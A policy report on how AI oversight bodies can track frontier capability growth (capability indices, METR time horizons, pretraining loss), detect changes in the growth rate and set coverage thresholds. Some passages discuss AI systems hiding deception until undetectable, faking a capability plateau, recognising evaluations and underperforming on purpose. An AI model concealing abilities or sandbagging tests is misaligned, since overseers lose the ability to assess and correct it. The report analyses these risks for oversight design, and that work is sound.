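# Designing AI oversight institutions for steady capability growth

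## What steady growth means and why oversight depends on it

AI oversight means checking AI systems for danger before and after release. Governments, companies and outside experts all take part, under a mix of laws, contracts and voluntary promises. Much of this work concerns frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Developers replace these models every few months, so anyone designing an oversight body has to assume something about how the next ones will differ. If capability rises steadily, the body can learn from each model how to handle the next. It would have to prepare correctly in advance for a sudden leap, because experience with today's models would teach it little. Steady growth is therefore an attractive assumption, and designers can easily rely on it too much.

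### Terms and a standing example

Steady growth means that capability rises by about the same amount each year on a stated scale. The scale is often a capability index, a single score that combines many tests so that people can compare models over time. A discontinuity is a jump far above what extrapolating past progress would have predicted. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, from a research group that studies how technologies develop, offers a convenient unit for such jumps: the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same gain. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.)

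In this report's standing example, which is invented, the frontier stands at 100 points and rises 12 points a year. Each developer releases a model every three months, and each model scores 3 points more than that developer's last. If the next frontier model scored 127 when the trend predicted 103, it would be 24 points above the trend, a discontinuity equal to two years of growth.

### Jumps, speed and calendar time

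People often confuse three separate questions: whether progress jumps, how fast it goes, and how much calendar time it leaves. The confusion usually comes from the word "takeoff", which refers to AI's passage from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. AI Impacts sets out two definitions of a slow takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it by duration, with a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries and a fast one lasting minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defines it by the shape of growth, calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A six-year transition could be slow by Christiano's definition but not by Bostrom's.

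Progress can also be very fast without any jump. In 2014, image generators called generative adversarial networks produced crude black-and-white faces. By late 2018 they produced nearly photorealistic faces, through a series of papers that each improved a little on the one before.

The time left before a dangerous ability appears depends on how fast capability grows and how many points away the ability is. In the standing example, an ability that appears at 124 points is two years off. If it appeared at 106 points, the same growth would leave six months. If capability grew just as steadily but at 48 points a year, the ability at 124 would also be six months off. A regulator who has established only that growth is steady therefore doesn't know how fast it is or how far away the danger lies.

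If growth is fast enough, the distinction between a jump and a steep slope may stop mattering. The essay *Continuity Assumptions* argues that a true cliff differs fundamentally from a slope that only looks like one from a distance. One reader objected with the example of a system that trains from a preschooler's level to far beyond human level in 24 hours. Its capabilities never jump, yet nobody would have time to do anything with the stages in between. The author replied that the developer could still halt the training, given a fast enough oversight loop. That is true, but safety then depends entirely on a loop that somebody must build beforehand, and continuity seemed to make such preparation unnecessary.

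### A straight line depends on the scale

"Linear" describes a curve drawn on a particular scale. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that every 6 points on the index go with a doubling in the length of task a model can complete, counted in hours of skilled human work. If a model at 100 points can do one-hour tasks, then

task length in hours = 2^((index − 100) / 6)

When the index rises 12 points a year, the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every six months. A model at 112 points handles four-hour tasks, one at 124 handles 16-hour tasks, and one at 136, three years from the start, handles 64-hour tasks. Growth is steady on either measure, because the index rises linearly, by a constant number of points a year, while task length grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time.

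The scale a rule-maker chooses affects when reviews happen, even if the rules look equally regular on paper. If a rule requires a new review after every 12 points, one is due each year. If it requires one after every additional 12 hours of task length, one is due in the first two years and four in the third.

Economic output is a more dramatic example. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* supposes that AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. If human output stays constant and AI output starts at a little over 1% of it, total output grows by about 2% in the first year, 7% in the second, 20% in the third, 50% in the fourth and 100% in the fifth. An official who watched only total growth would see it go from ordinary to disruptive within five years, even though AI output grew at a constant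 rate throughout.

### Steady on the index, abrupt on the task

An index combines many tests, and combining tends to smooth out the bumps. Danger may turn on one task, such as breaking into a particular kind of computer system without help. A common way to relate the two is the logistic curve:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−(index − D) / s))

Here D is the index score at which a model succeeds half the time, and s sets how sharply success depends on the score. Each increase of s points multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. The standing example now also assumes D = 112 and s = 3.

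| Months from now | Frontier index | Success on the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2% |
| 3 | 103 | 5% |
| 6 | 106 | 12% |
| 9 | 109 | 27% |
| 12 | 112 | 50% |
| 15 | 115 | 73% |
| 18 | 118 | 88% |
| 21 | 121 | 95% |
| 24 | 124 | 98% |

The frontier gains exactly 3 points in every row, but success on the task rises from 5% to 95% within eighteen months, with most of that change in a single year. In general, going from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4 × s points, which here is a little over 13 points, or about thirteen months. If s were 1.5, it would take less than seven months.

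Success rates on real tasks may well rise that steeply, because many tasks are chains of steps. If a job has twenty steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole job 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the job 82% of the time. Repeated attempts also make trouble likely sooner. The month 3 model succeeds once in twenty tries, so someone who can make ten independent tries with it has about a 40% chance of at least one success.

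Steady progress in aviation also produced an abrupt change. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, traces the record speed for crossing the Atlantic, which ocean liners held for about eighty years with small gains. Aeroplanes flew faster and farther from 1903 on, but they did not affect the record until their range reached roughly 1,600 miles. In 1919 the first non-stop flight crossed at about four times the liners' best average speed. Grace makes the same point about the first intercontinental missiles in 1957, and adds that an observer of the rocket trends could plausibly have forecast that jump. This is somewhat encouraging for oversight, because the abrupt change was foreseeable. However, foreseeing it required following range and speed separately and knowing the range needed to cross.

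### What an institution gains from continuity

The first benefit of steady growth is that overseers can extrapolate capability. In the running example, a testing body can expect a score near 112 in a year and start now on the tests that such a model will need. The effects of that capability are harder to extrapolate. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes forecasts Daniel Kokotajlo made in 2021 about AI in 2026. His technical forecasts were strikingly accurate, but those about social effects mostly got the direction of change wrong.

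Weaker systems also fail first, and their failures serve as warnings. *Continuity Assumptions* describes a developer who keeps testing a model in training on "tripwires", tasks that would reveal an ability to deceive. If ability grows continuously, the model will go through a period of deceiving badly before it becomes dangerously good at it, and researchers can use that period to study the model and try out remedies. How much warning they get depends on how thoroughly they test. In the table above, an evaluator who gives today's model 500 attempts at the dangerous task should see about nine successes. An evaluator who stops at 50 attempts will see none about 40% of the time, and may report that the ability does not exist.

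Finally, people can correct a rule or safeguard between one model and the next. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives the example of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Developers discover them in one version and patch them in the next. This is tolerable as long as each version can do only slightly more damage than the one before.

Some developers have built their release policy on this reasoning. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected AGI to arrive at a single discontinuous moment, and at first held back its GPT-2 model out of caution. The company now sees a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one in public use. This conclusion also suits OpenAI commercially, because it sells access to its models. The Machine Intelligence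 Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from AI, questions what OpenAI means by "continuous" in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* and objects that the plan rests on unproven assumptions. OpenAI partly concedes this, calling lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones.

### Will there be a jump?

Christiano made the best-known case for continuity in a 2018 essay, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) go through passage by passage. He argues that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one that already brings nearly as much economic growth and military power. He expects this because developers aim for usefulness, and qualities that people aim for tend to improve gradually. Most technologies consist of many small inventions and work fairly well with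 a few of them missing. When many groups compete for the same goal, one of them also usually builds a cheaper, clumsier version first.

The human species is the obvious counterexample to steady growth. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery as humans but have had far less effect on the planet. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, so their lack of it is weak evidence about a process that does select for it.

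Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, grants that there will be precursors but denies that they will have proportionate effects. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly 80% as well as the Flyer. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, used few new techniques but still broke the trend in playing strength. As Yudkowsky puts it, "The real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways." He also expects a break once AI systems can redesign themselves, a process people have no experience with.

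Yudkowsky argues that an AI that could hide 95% of what its actions mean would not act, because it would expect to get caught, but that it might act once it could hide everything. The behaviour would then start suddenly even though the ability grew smoothly, and there may never be a period of clumsy, visible deception for the tripwires to catch. A reader of *Continuity Assumptions* raised a related worry, that a misaligned system could fake a plateau at about human level until it was much stronger. Warnings from weaker systems are therefore more dependable for abilities that a model has no reason to hide than for deception itself.

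Much of this disagreement is about how technology produces effects. On that question, a designer can accept much of Yudkowsky's view and still assume steady growth on an index. The logistic table already shows an abrupt effect without a jump in the underlying capability. Self-improving AI is different because it could also break the trend in the index.

Past technologies give a starting estimate of how often progress jumps suddenly. Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends and found ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its previous trend. The clearest example is nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half the power of TNT by weight to twice its power. In 1945, nuclear weapons raised that to around 4,500 times. Averaged across the trends, such jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1% a year and accounted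 for about 14% of all progress. The group chose many of the trends because someone suspected a jump, so the rate for technology in general is probably lower. AI Impacts also reviewed arguments that AGI is a special case, including those based on human evolution, self-improvement and the possibility of one simple master algorithm. It found none of them convincing but treats the question as open.

That is fair evidence against a jump of a century's progress, but it is much less reassuring for an oversight body, which far smaller jumps could defeat. Grace describes progress in computer chess as so smooth that a point four years ahead of trend stands out. In the running example, four years of progress is 48 points, so a jump of that size would put the gains of sixteen releases into one. Grace also noticed that jumps tend to coincide with changes in the growth rate. Of the 15 trends whose growth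 rate changed sharply, 14 had a discontinuity at the same time as such a change. Grace calls this a quick observation, but if the pattern is real, a regulator who sees a jump should expect faster progress in the years after it too.

### The slower clock of adoption

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that what matters for society is the use of AI, which moves far more slowly than its capabilities. They separate invention (new AI methods) from innovation (products built with them), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use one) and diffusion (the spread of use through society). Each stage has its own speed limit. Electric power hardly showed up in productivity figures for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their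 buildings and reorganise the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. These figures are more than two years old and use has grown since, but trying a tool is still different from reorganising work around it.

The limits are even tighter where errors have serious consequences. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in internal checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer in testing but was no help in practice. Experiences like this make hospitals and their regulators slow to accept new tools. On this view, a sudden advance in AI methods would not suddenly change the economy.

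If that is right, institutions have more time than the index suggests, at least for harms that come through ordinary use. Misuse is a large exception, as the argument's own proponents point out. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, a newsletter that shares its title with the essay, note that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Their case about misuse rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on resilience, meaning stronger defences throughout society, which they prefer to restrictions on release. So a labour ministry can reasonably plan by the pace of adoption, but a body responsible for cyberattacks has to plan by the pace of capability.

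### Steady does not mean manageable

Even when growth is perfectly steady, a rule can be out of date by the time it takes effect. In the standing example, an agency studies today's models, which score 100 points, and takes two years to turn its findings into a binding rule. By then the frontier is at 124 points, each developer has released eight more models, and the success rate on the dangerous task in the table has risen from 2% to 98%. There was no sudden jump, and the agency could have forecast every one of those scores on its first day and still have written a rule suited to the older models.

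Steady growth can even weaken the response to AI, because people get used to small changes and no single release in an unremarkable series prompts a legislature to act. In his essay, Christiano expected very powerful AI to emerge in a world that was already alarmed. Yudkowsky replied that Covid was fairly predictable too, yet governments and regulators kept reacting to it at their own pace and in their own way.

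Technology policy scholars have long called part of this problem the Collingridge dilemma, after the British scholar David Collingridge. Early in a technology's life, it is easy to change course, but nobody yet knows what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is plain, businesses and habits depend on the technology and change is hard. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, describes how deep uncertainty about AI's path makes delay look sensible, even though delay carries its own risks. Steady growth reduces the uncertainty, since weaker models give some advance knowledge of what stronger ones will do. But it does not make later change any easier, because every release that passes without incident adds users and investors with something to lose from a later restriction.

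Some harms also have no critical moment. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, government and culture in many small steps, without any AI seizing power. Governments and employers pay attention to people partly because they need people's labour and taxes. That need shrinks as AI takes over more of the work, though each firm or ministry may have a good reason for handing over another task. *Continuity Assumptions* describes an outcome in which developers succeed almost perfectly in making individual systems do what people intend, yet humanity still ends up powerless and with no idea what is going on. An oversight body that assesses each new model separately could correctly conclude every three months that the latest one is not dangerous, even as this happens.

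An institution for steady growth therefore needs to act fast enough to keep up, and to track the total change in capability as well as the latest step. There are four main candidates. Review boards are standing panels that examine a model, or a change to one, and advise or decide on whether it should go ahead. Licensing requires a developer to get official permission before releasing a model, or before operating at all. Staged release opens a model to larger and larger groups of users, and requires evidence at each stage before moving to the next. Scheduled updating of standards commits a regulator to reopen its rules at set times and to gather new evidence for each review.

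## Checking whether growth is steady

A licensing office, a review board and a standards body would all set their timetables by how fast frontier AI capabilities grow, so somebody has to measure that growth and notice when its speed changes. No instrument measures capability directly, so as of December 2026 the people who track it rely mainly on an index built from many tests, the length of the tasks that models can complete, and how well a model predicts text before post-training. The test-based measures show fast growth with no clear break in early 2026, but OpenAI's text-prediction figures show a sharp break then.

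### The capability index

Any single test eventually stops being useful for tracking growth as models improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that a bad model and a terrible one both score 0% on a hard test, so the test can't distinguish them. The same problem occurs when scores approach 100%. In the running example, a model that improves from 112 to 115 points goes from 50% to 73% on the dangerous task, which would mean 46 more correct answers on a 200-question test of that difficulty. A model that improves from 124 to 127 would get only about two more, which could be due to luck alone.

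Ho and colleagues get round this by putting different tests on a common scale. Some models have taken both an old test and a newer, harder one, and comparing their scores shows how much harder the new one is. The researchers assume that scores on every test follow the same kind of logistic curve as success on the dangerous task. They give each model a capability, and each test its own difficulty and steepness, choosing the values that best reproduce the recorded scores.

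The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI, scores models without requiring each one to take every test. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, it includes 37 tests. Its units are arbitrary, with the scale fixed by scores of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5.

Epoch AI fits one straight line to the record-setting models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It fits a second line to the record-setting reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, from September 2024 on. The first line rises 6 points a year and the second rises 14. When OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, the second line was already 4.7 points above the first, which equals about nine months of progress at the first line's rate.

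Two lines will always fit past data better than one, so they should be compared on how well they predict later data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a test that an oversight body could copy. Epoch fitted eight candidate curves to the early data, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date. It checked how well each curve predicted the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three of four measures, with growth two to three times faster for reasoning models. A single line did best on the fourth, a set of coding puzzles that allows five attempts and no outside tools.

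Several other accelerating curves fit the data nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine an exact growth rate. The three measures that showed acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, where developers can train models heavily because a computer can check the answers. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, since all three may reflect the same kind of training.

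The newest score is harder to interpret. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 174, against a previous record of 169. Epoch's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, predicts a frontier score of about 168 for that date, so Fable 5.2 was about 6 points, or five months, ahead of trend. Epoch also calculates a range that should contain the next record-setting model's score nine times in ten, and 174 is at the top of that range. A score that high would occur about one time in twenty even if the trend had not changed. Bogaart and colleagues call it "just one data point". Epoch had also just changed its scoring method, which moved scores by about a point on average and makes the comparison slightly less precise.

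A growth rate calculated over a few months depends on where it starts and ends. The index rose at about 27 points a year, almost twice the trend, between Claude Fable 5 in June, at 162.5, and Fable 5.2 in November. But the June record had not been beaten by mid-August, when it was two points below the trend line, so this calculation starts from a low point relative to the trend and ends at a high one. The individual scores are also uncertain, with Epoch's 90% interval for Fable 5 running from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to nearly half a year of trend growth.

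### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in hours of human work. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks. Success tends to fall as tasks get longer, roughly along this curve:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

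The unit is easy to grasp, which is probably why the measure became well known, but it has become hard to use at the frontier. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with five for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 95% interval for the Opus 4.6 estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a spread of more than three and a half doublings, or about two years of growth at the long-run pace. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them it could only guess how long a person would need.

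The estimated growth rate is more robust than the estimated horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons changed much more. Counting the people who failed a task raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. If every horizon is off by the same factor, the growth rate is unaffected, so the measure is better suited to checking for steady growth than to setting a rule that applies at a particular horizon, such as 40 hours. However, ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, which would affect the growth rate.

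A constant doubling time may also hide uneven progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. An agency that watched only the horizon could have mistaken the easier gains below 30 minutes for a sudden speedup in progress.

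METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tried to improve measurement at the top of the scale by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models lag on work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

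*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from the capability index with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap probably comes from Naam's conversion of index scores into hours. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections imply.

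### Pretraining loss

Developers first train a model to predict huge amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. Then they train it further, largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Pretraining loss measures the result of the first stage only. The developer takes text or code the model has never seen, has the model assign a probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word), and averages:

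loss = −average of ln(probability given to the token that actually came next)

If the model typically gives the right token a probability of 50%, its loss, also called log-perplexity, is about 0.69. Unlike a test, loss has no top score that models can reach, and Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has remained useful while many tests became obsolete. It is also available as soon as pretraining ends, which may be months before release.

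Companies rarely publish their models' losses. In November 2026, OpenAI released the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on code from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight segments to these losses for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. In relative terms, the typical probability a model gave to the right token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. The ratio depends on the curve fitted, and METR's range is roughly four to ten times, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

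The flat stretch before the break is a serious objection to using loss alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. On Epoch's index, those models differ by nearly 30 points. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, shared Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He argues that large-scale reinforcement learning raised index scores a great deal while barely changing loss. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but index scores of 127 and 149. OpenAI released them eleven months apart, and an overseer with only the loss figures would have seen almost no progress in that time.

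Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much capability growth loss fails to capture in general. The study uses open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, so outsiders can measure their loss. Among models with the same loss, index scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35–75%). Ivanov isn't sure the result carries over to the leading companies' closed models. If it did, their scores would still rise about 6 points a year with no change in loss.

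### Explaining the 2026 break

METR had expected a break in loss to appear in test results as well, but Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's index nor METR's own capability index has a break at that date. On 5 December METR researchers offered a hypothesis that might explain this, in a research note that had less review than METR's reports. Models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning, and getting better at this can raise test scores while loss stays almost flat. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in this way until 2025 and mainly through pretraining since. Total capability could then rise steadily even though the source of the gains changed.

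The LessWrong user gw thinks OpenAI was catching up (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). In gw's view, the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, around March 2026. If so, the break was a one-off, and loss should fall more slowly again once the backlog is used up. Gw criticises METR for leaving this explanation out of its November analysis.

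Anthropic's curve offers a partial check. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat. The smaller break fits gw's account of OpenAI, but the presence of any break at Anthropic suggests there is a more general cause too, though the companies measured loss on different data. OpenAI's curve may also mean less than it appears to. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, and reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that its set of test code is small.

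The explanation that matters most for oversight is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, because growth could then keep accelerating. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. One of METR's *Notes* argues that, on standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what individual researchers get done. METR also assessed Anthropic from the inside. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that gains on the company's in-house index came 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, and that METR thought AI probably drove much of this but had no decisive evidence. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's overall progress was about twice the historical rate, with anything from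 1.3 to 3 times unsurprising, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up was due to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

There is a good rival explanation here too. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread that is still running, splits the index by company. OpenAI's growth rate roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, but because each led the field after its own speed-up, the combined frontier can look as if it is accelerating repeatedly. Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, suspects that Anthropic's speed-up came from the same reinforcement learning gains as OpenAI's, a year later. If so, growth should settle at its new rate. An oversight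 body that tracks each developer separately could test this within a year or so, because research that accelerates itself should produce a second speed-up at the same company.

### How steady growth has been

The evidence supports steady growth in stretches, but not a constant rate over the whole period an oversight body has to plan for. Frontier index scores have stayed within a few points of a straight line for a year or two at a time, and nothing since 2023 resembles the jumps of a century's progress that Grace and colleagues looked for. But the slope more than doubled in 2024, and it may be changing again now. The agency in the standing example needs two years to write a rule, so on this record there is a real chance that the growth rate will change before it finishes. The agency can use the current slope to plan next year's tests, but it needs a way to tell when that slope no longer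 holds.

### When scores carry consequences

All these measures began as research tools, and companies had little reason to distort most of them except to look good. If a high score meant a delayed release, developers would have a reason to look worse. In a reply to Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Zach Stein-Perlman thinks a developer could easily raise a model's measured loss with little harm to the abilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial, but considers loss harder to game than most alternatives. A developer could also obey a limit on loss honestly and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit wouldn't cover.

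Losses are also hard to compare between companies. Loss is an average per token, and Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, each with a total loss of 0.9 per word. If one uses 1.25 tokens per word and the other 1.5, their losses per token are 0.72 and 0.60. That gap equals about nine months of OpenAI's recent progress, but it comes entirely from how the models split text. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove the error if both developers used the same test text, but each currently uses its own.

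Models may also recognise when they are being tested. METR's notes describe a study of 19 alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as people intend) and 36 capability evaluations, in which recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. A model that knows what a test is for could underperform on purpose. Tests can also overstate ability. Roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular automated test would not have satisfied the software's maintainers. An overseer can reduce these problems by keeping some test material secret and replacing it often, but new material makes it harder to compare scores over time, which is necessary for checking growth.

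### How long a change goes unnoticed

Suppose that in the standing example growth doubles today, from 12 to 24 points a year, and nobody announces it. The overseer compares each new score with the old trend line and has set an alarm at a fixed height above it. The frontier pulls away from the line at 24 − 12 = 12 points a year, so

detection delay in years = alarm height / (new growth rate − old growth rate)

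An alarm set 6 points above trend goes off after 6 / 12 of a year, or six months. By then the frontier is at 112 points instead of the 106 expected under the old trend, and success on the dangerous task is 50% instead of 12%. A smaller change takes longer to detect. If growth rose only to 18 points a year, the same alarm would take a full year to go off, and the frontier would have reached 118.

Because scores are noisy, lowering the alarm threshold would cause more false alarms, meaning alarms that go off when growth is still 12 points a year. Suppose each score differs from the frontier's true level by a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, slightly more than the scatter in Epoch's data, and the overseer gets one score every three months.

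| Alarm height above trend | Detection delay if growth doubles | Success on the dangerous task by then | Chance of a false alarm in a normal year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 3 months | 12% | 50% |
| 6 points | 6 months | 50% | 9% |
| 9 points | 9 months | 88% | 0.5% |

The delays in the table assume a score with no noise. With noise, the 6-point alarm has a 58% chance of going off by month 6 and a 93% chance by month 9. More developers mean more false alarms. If five of them each release a frontier model every quarter, the overseer sees 20 scores a year, and the chance that at least one sets off the 6-point alarm by luck rises from 9% to 37%. The overseer could correct for this by raising the alarm's threshold, but that would lengthen the delay.

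An alarm also doesn't show whether capability jumped once or started growing faster. A single jump of 6 points and a doubled growth rate look identical at month 6. After a jump, later scores stay about 6 points above the old trend line. If growth has doubled, they are 9 points above it at month 9 and 12 points above it at month 12, when the difference starts to stand out from the noise. Fitting a new slope takes about as long. Three scores over six months give the growth rate only to within about 17 points a year either way, and five scores over a year give it to within about 7. Claude Fable 5.2, 6 points above Epoch's trend, would have set off the 6-point alarm, and the overseer would now be waiting for the next few releases to learn which change had occurred.

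How low to set the alarm threshold therefore depends on what the alarm triggers. A false alarm every other year does little harm if it leads to a month of extra testing, but a lot if it halts releases.

All these delays also start from the first model an overseer can test. If a developer uses each model internally for three months before releasing it, an overseer who sees only released models learns of the doubled growth after nine months instead of six. Access to internal test scores would remove those extra three months. Loss figures could arrive even sooner, since a developer has them before reinforcement learning begins, but they would not reflect a speed-up that came from the later training.

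## Deciding who is covered when the frontier keeps moving

An overseer who can measure growth still has to decide which developers to oversee. Most rules on frontier models set a threshold above which duties such as testing and reporting begin. The threshold is usually an amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under steady growth, every developer's training compute keeps rising, so the group above the threshold can change even if nobody amends the rule.

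### Fixed and moving lines

A fixed threshold stays at one value until somebody changes it, while a moving threshold stays a set distance below the leading model and rises whenever the leader improves. In the standing example, a developer's best model scores 88, 12 points behind the leader. A fixed line at 100 covers this developer after one year. A line 6 points below the leader never does, because the developer stays 12 points behind. In two years the developer will have a model that scores 112, which is stronger than today's best and completes the dangerous task half the time, and the moving line will not have required anyone to review it.

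Now suppose there is a long queue of developers, each 3 points behind the one in front and all improving at the same rate.

| Years from now | Leader's score | Developers at or above a fixed line at 100 | Developers at or above a line 6 points below the leader | Best model below the moving line | That model's success on the dangerous task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 3 | 91 | 0.1% |
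| 1 | 112 | 5 | 3 | 103 | 5% |
| 2 | 124 | 9 | 3 | 115 | 73% |
| 3 | 136 | 13 | 3 | 127 | 99% |

With the fixed line, the best exempt model always scores 97 and fails at the dangerous task more than 99 times in 100, but the regulator has four more developers to oversee each year. With the moving line, the regulator only ever oversees three developers, and a review team of constant size can examine them thoroughly. But by the third year, one of the exempt models almost always succeeds at the task.

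Whether the threshold for coverage should stay fixed or move with the frontier depends on the harm. A model that finds flaws in software becomes less dangerous once defenders have used a stronger one to find and fix the same flaws. Instructions for making a pathogen stay just as effective no matter how strong other models become. A moving threshold therefore makes most sense where the best models can protect people against the rest, and a fixed one makes more sense elsewhere.

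A moving line also works badly when growth stops being steady. If the leader's next model jumped to 127, the line would rise to 121 and every other developer would immediately become exempt, even though their models were no weaker than before.

### The lines now in law

The European Union's AI Act sets a fixed threshold of 10^25 training operations. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. The developer must notify the European Commission and take on extra safety duties, though it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission may amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated. The amendment is made by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

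The Commission can also apply the rules to models below the threshold. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that the Commission may consider other evidence, such as test results, the size of the training data or whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to a risky model that falls outside the numerical criteria.

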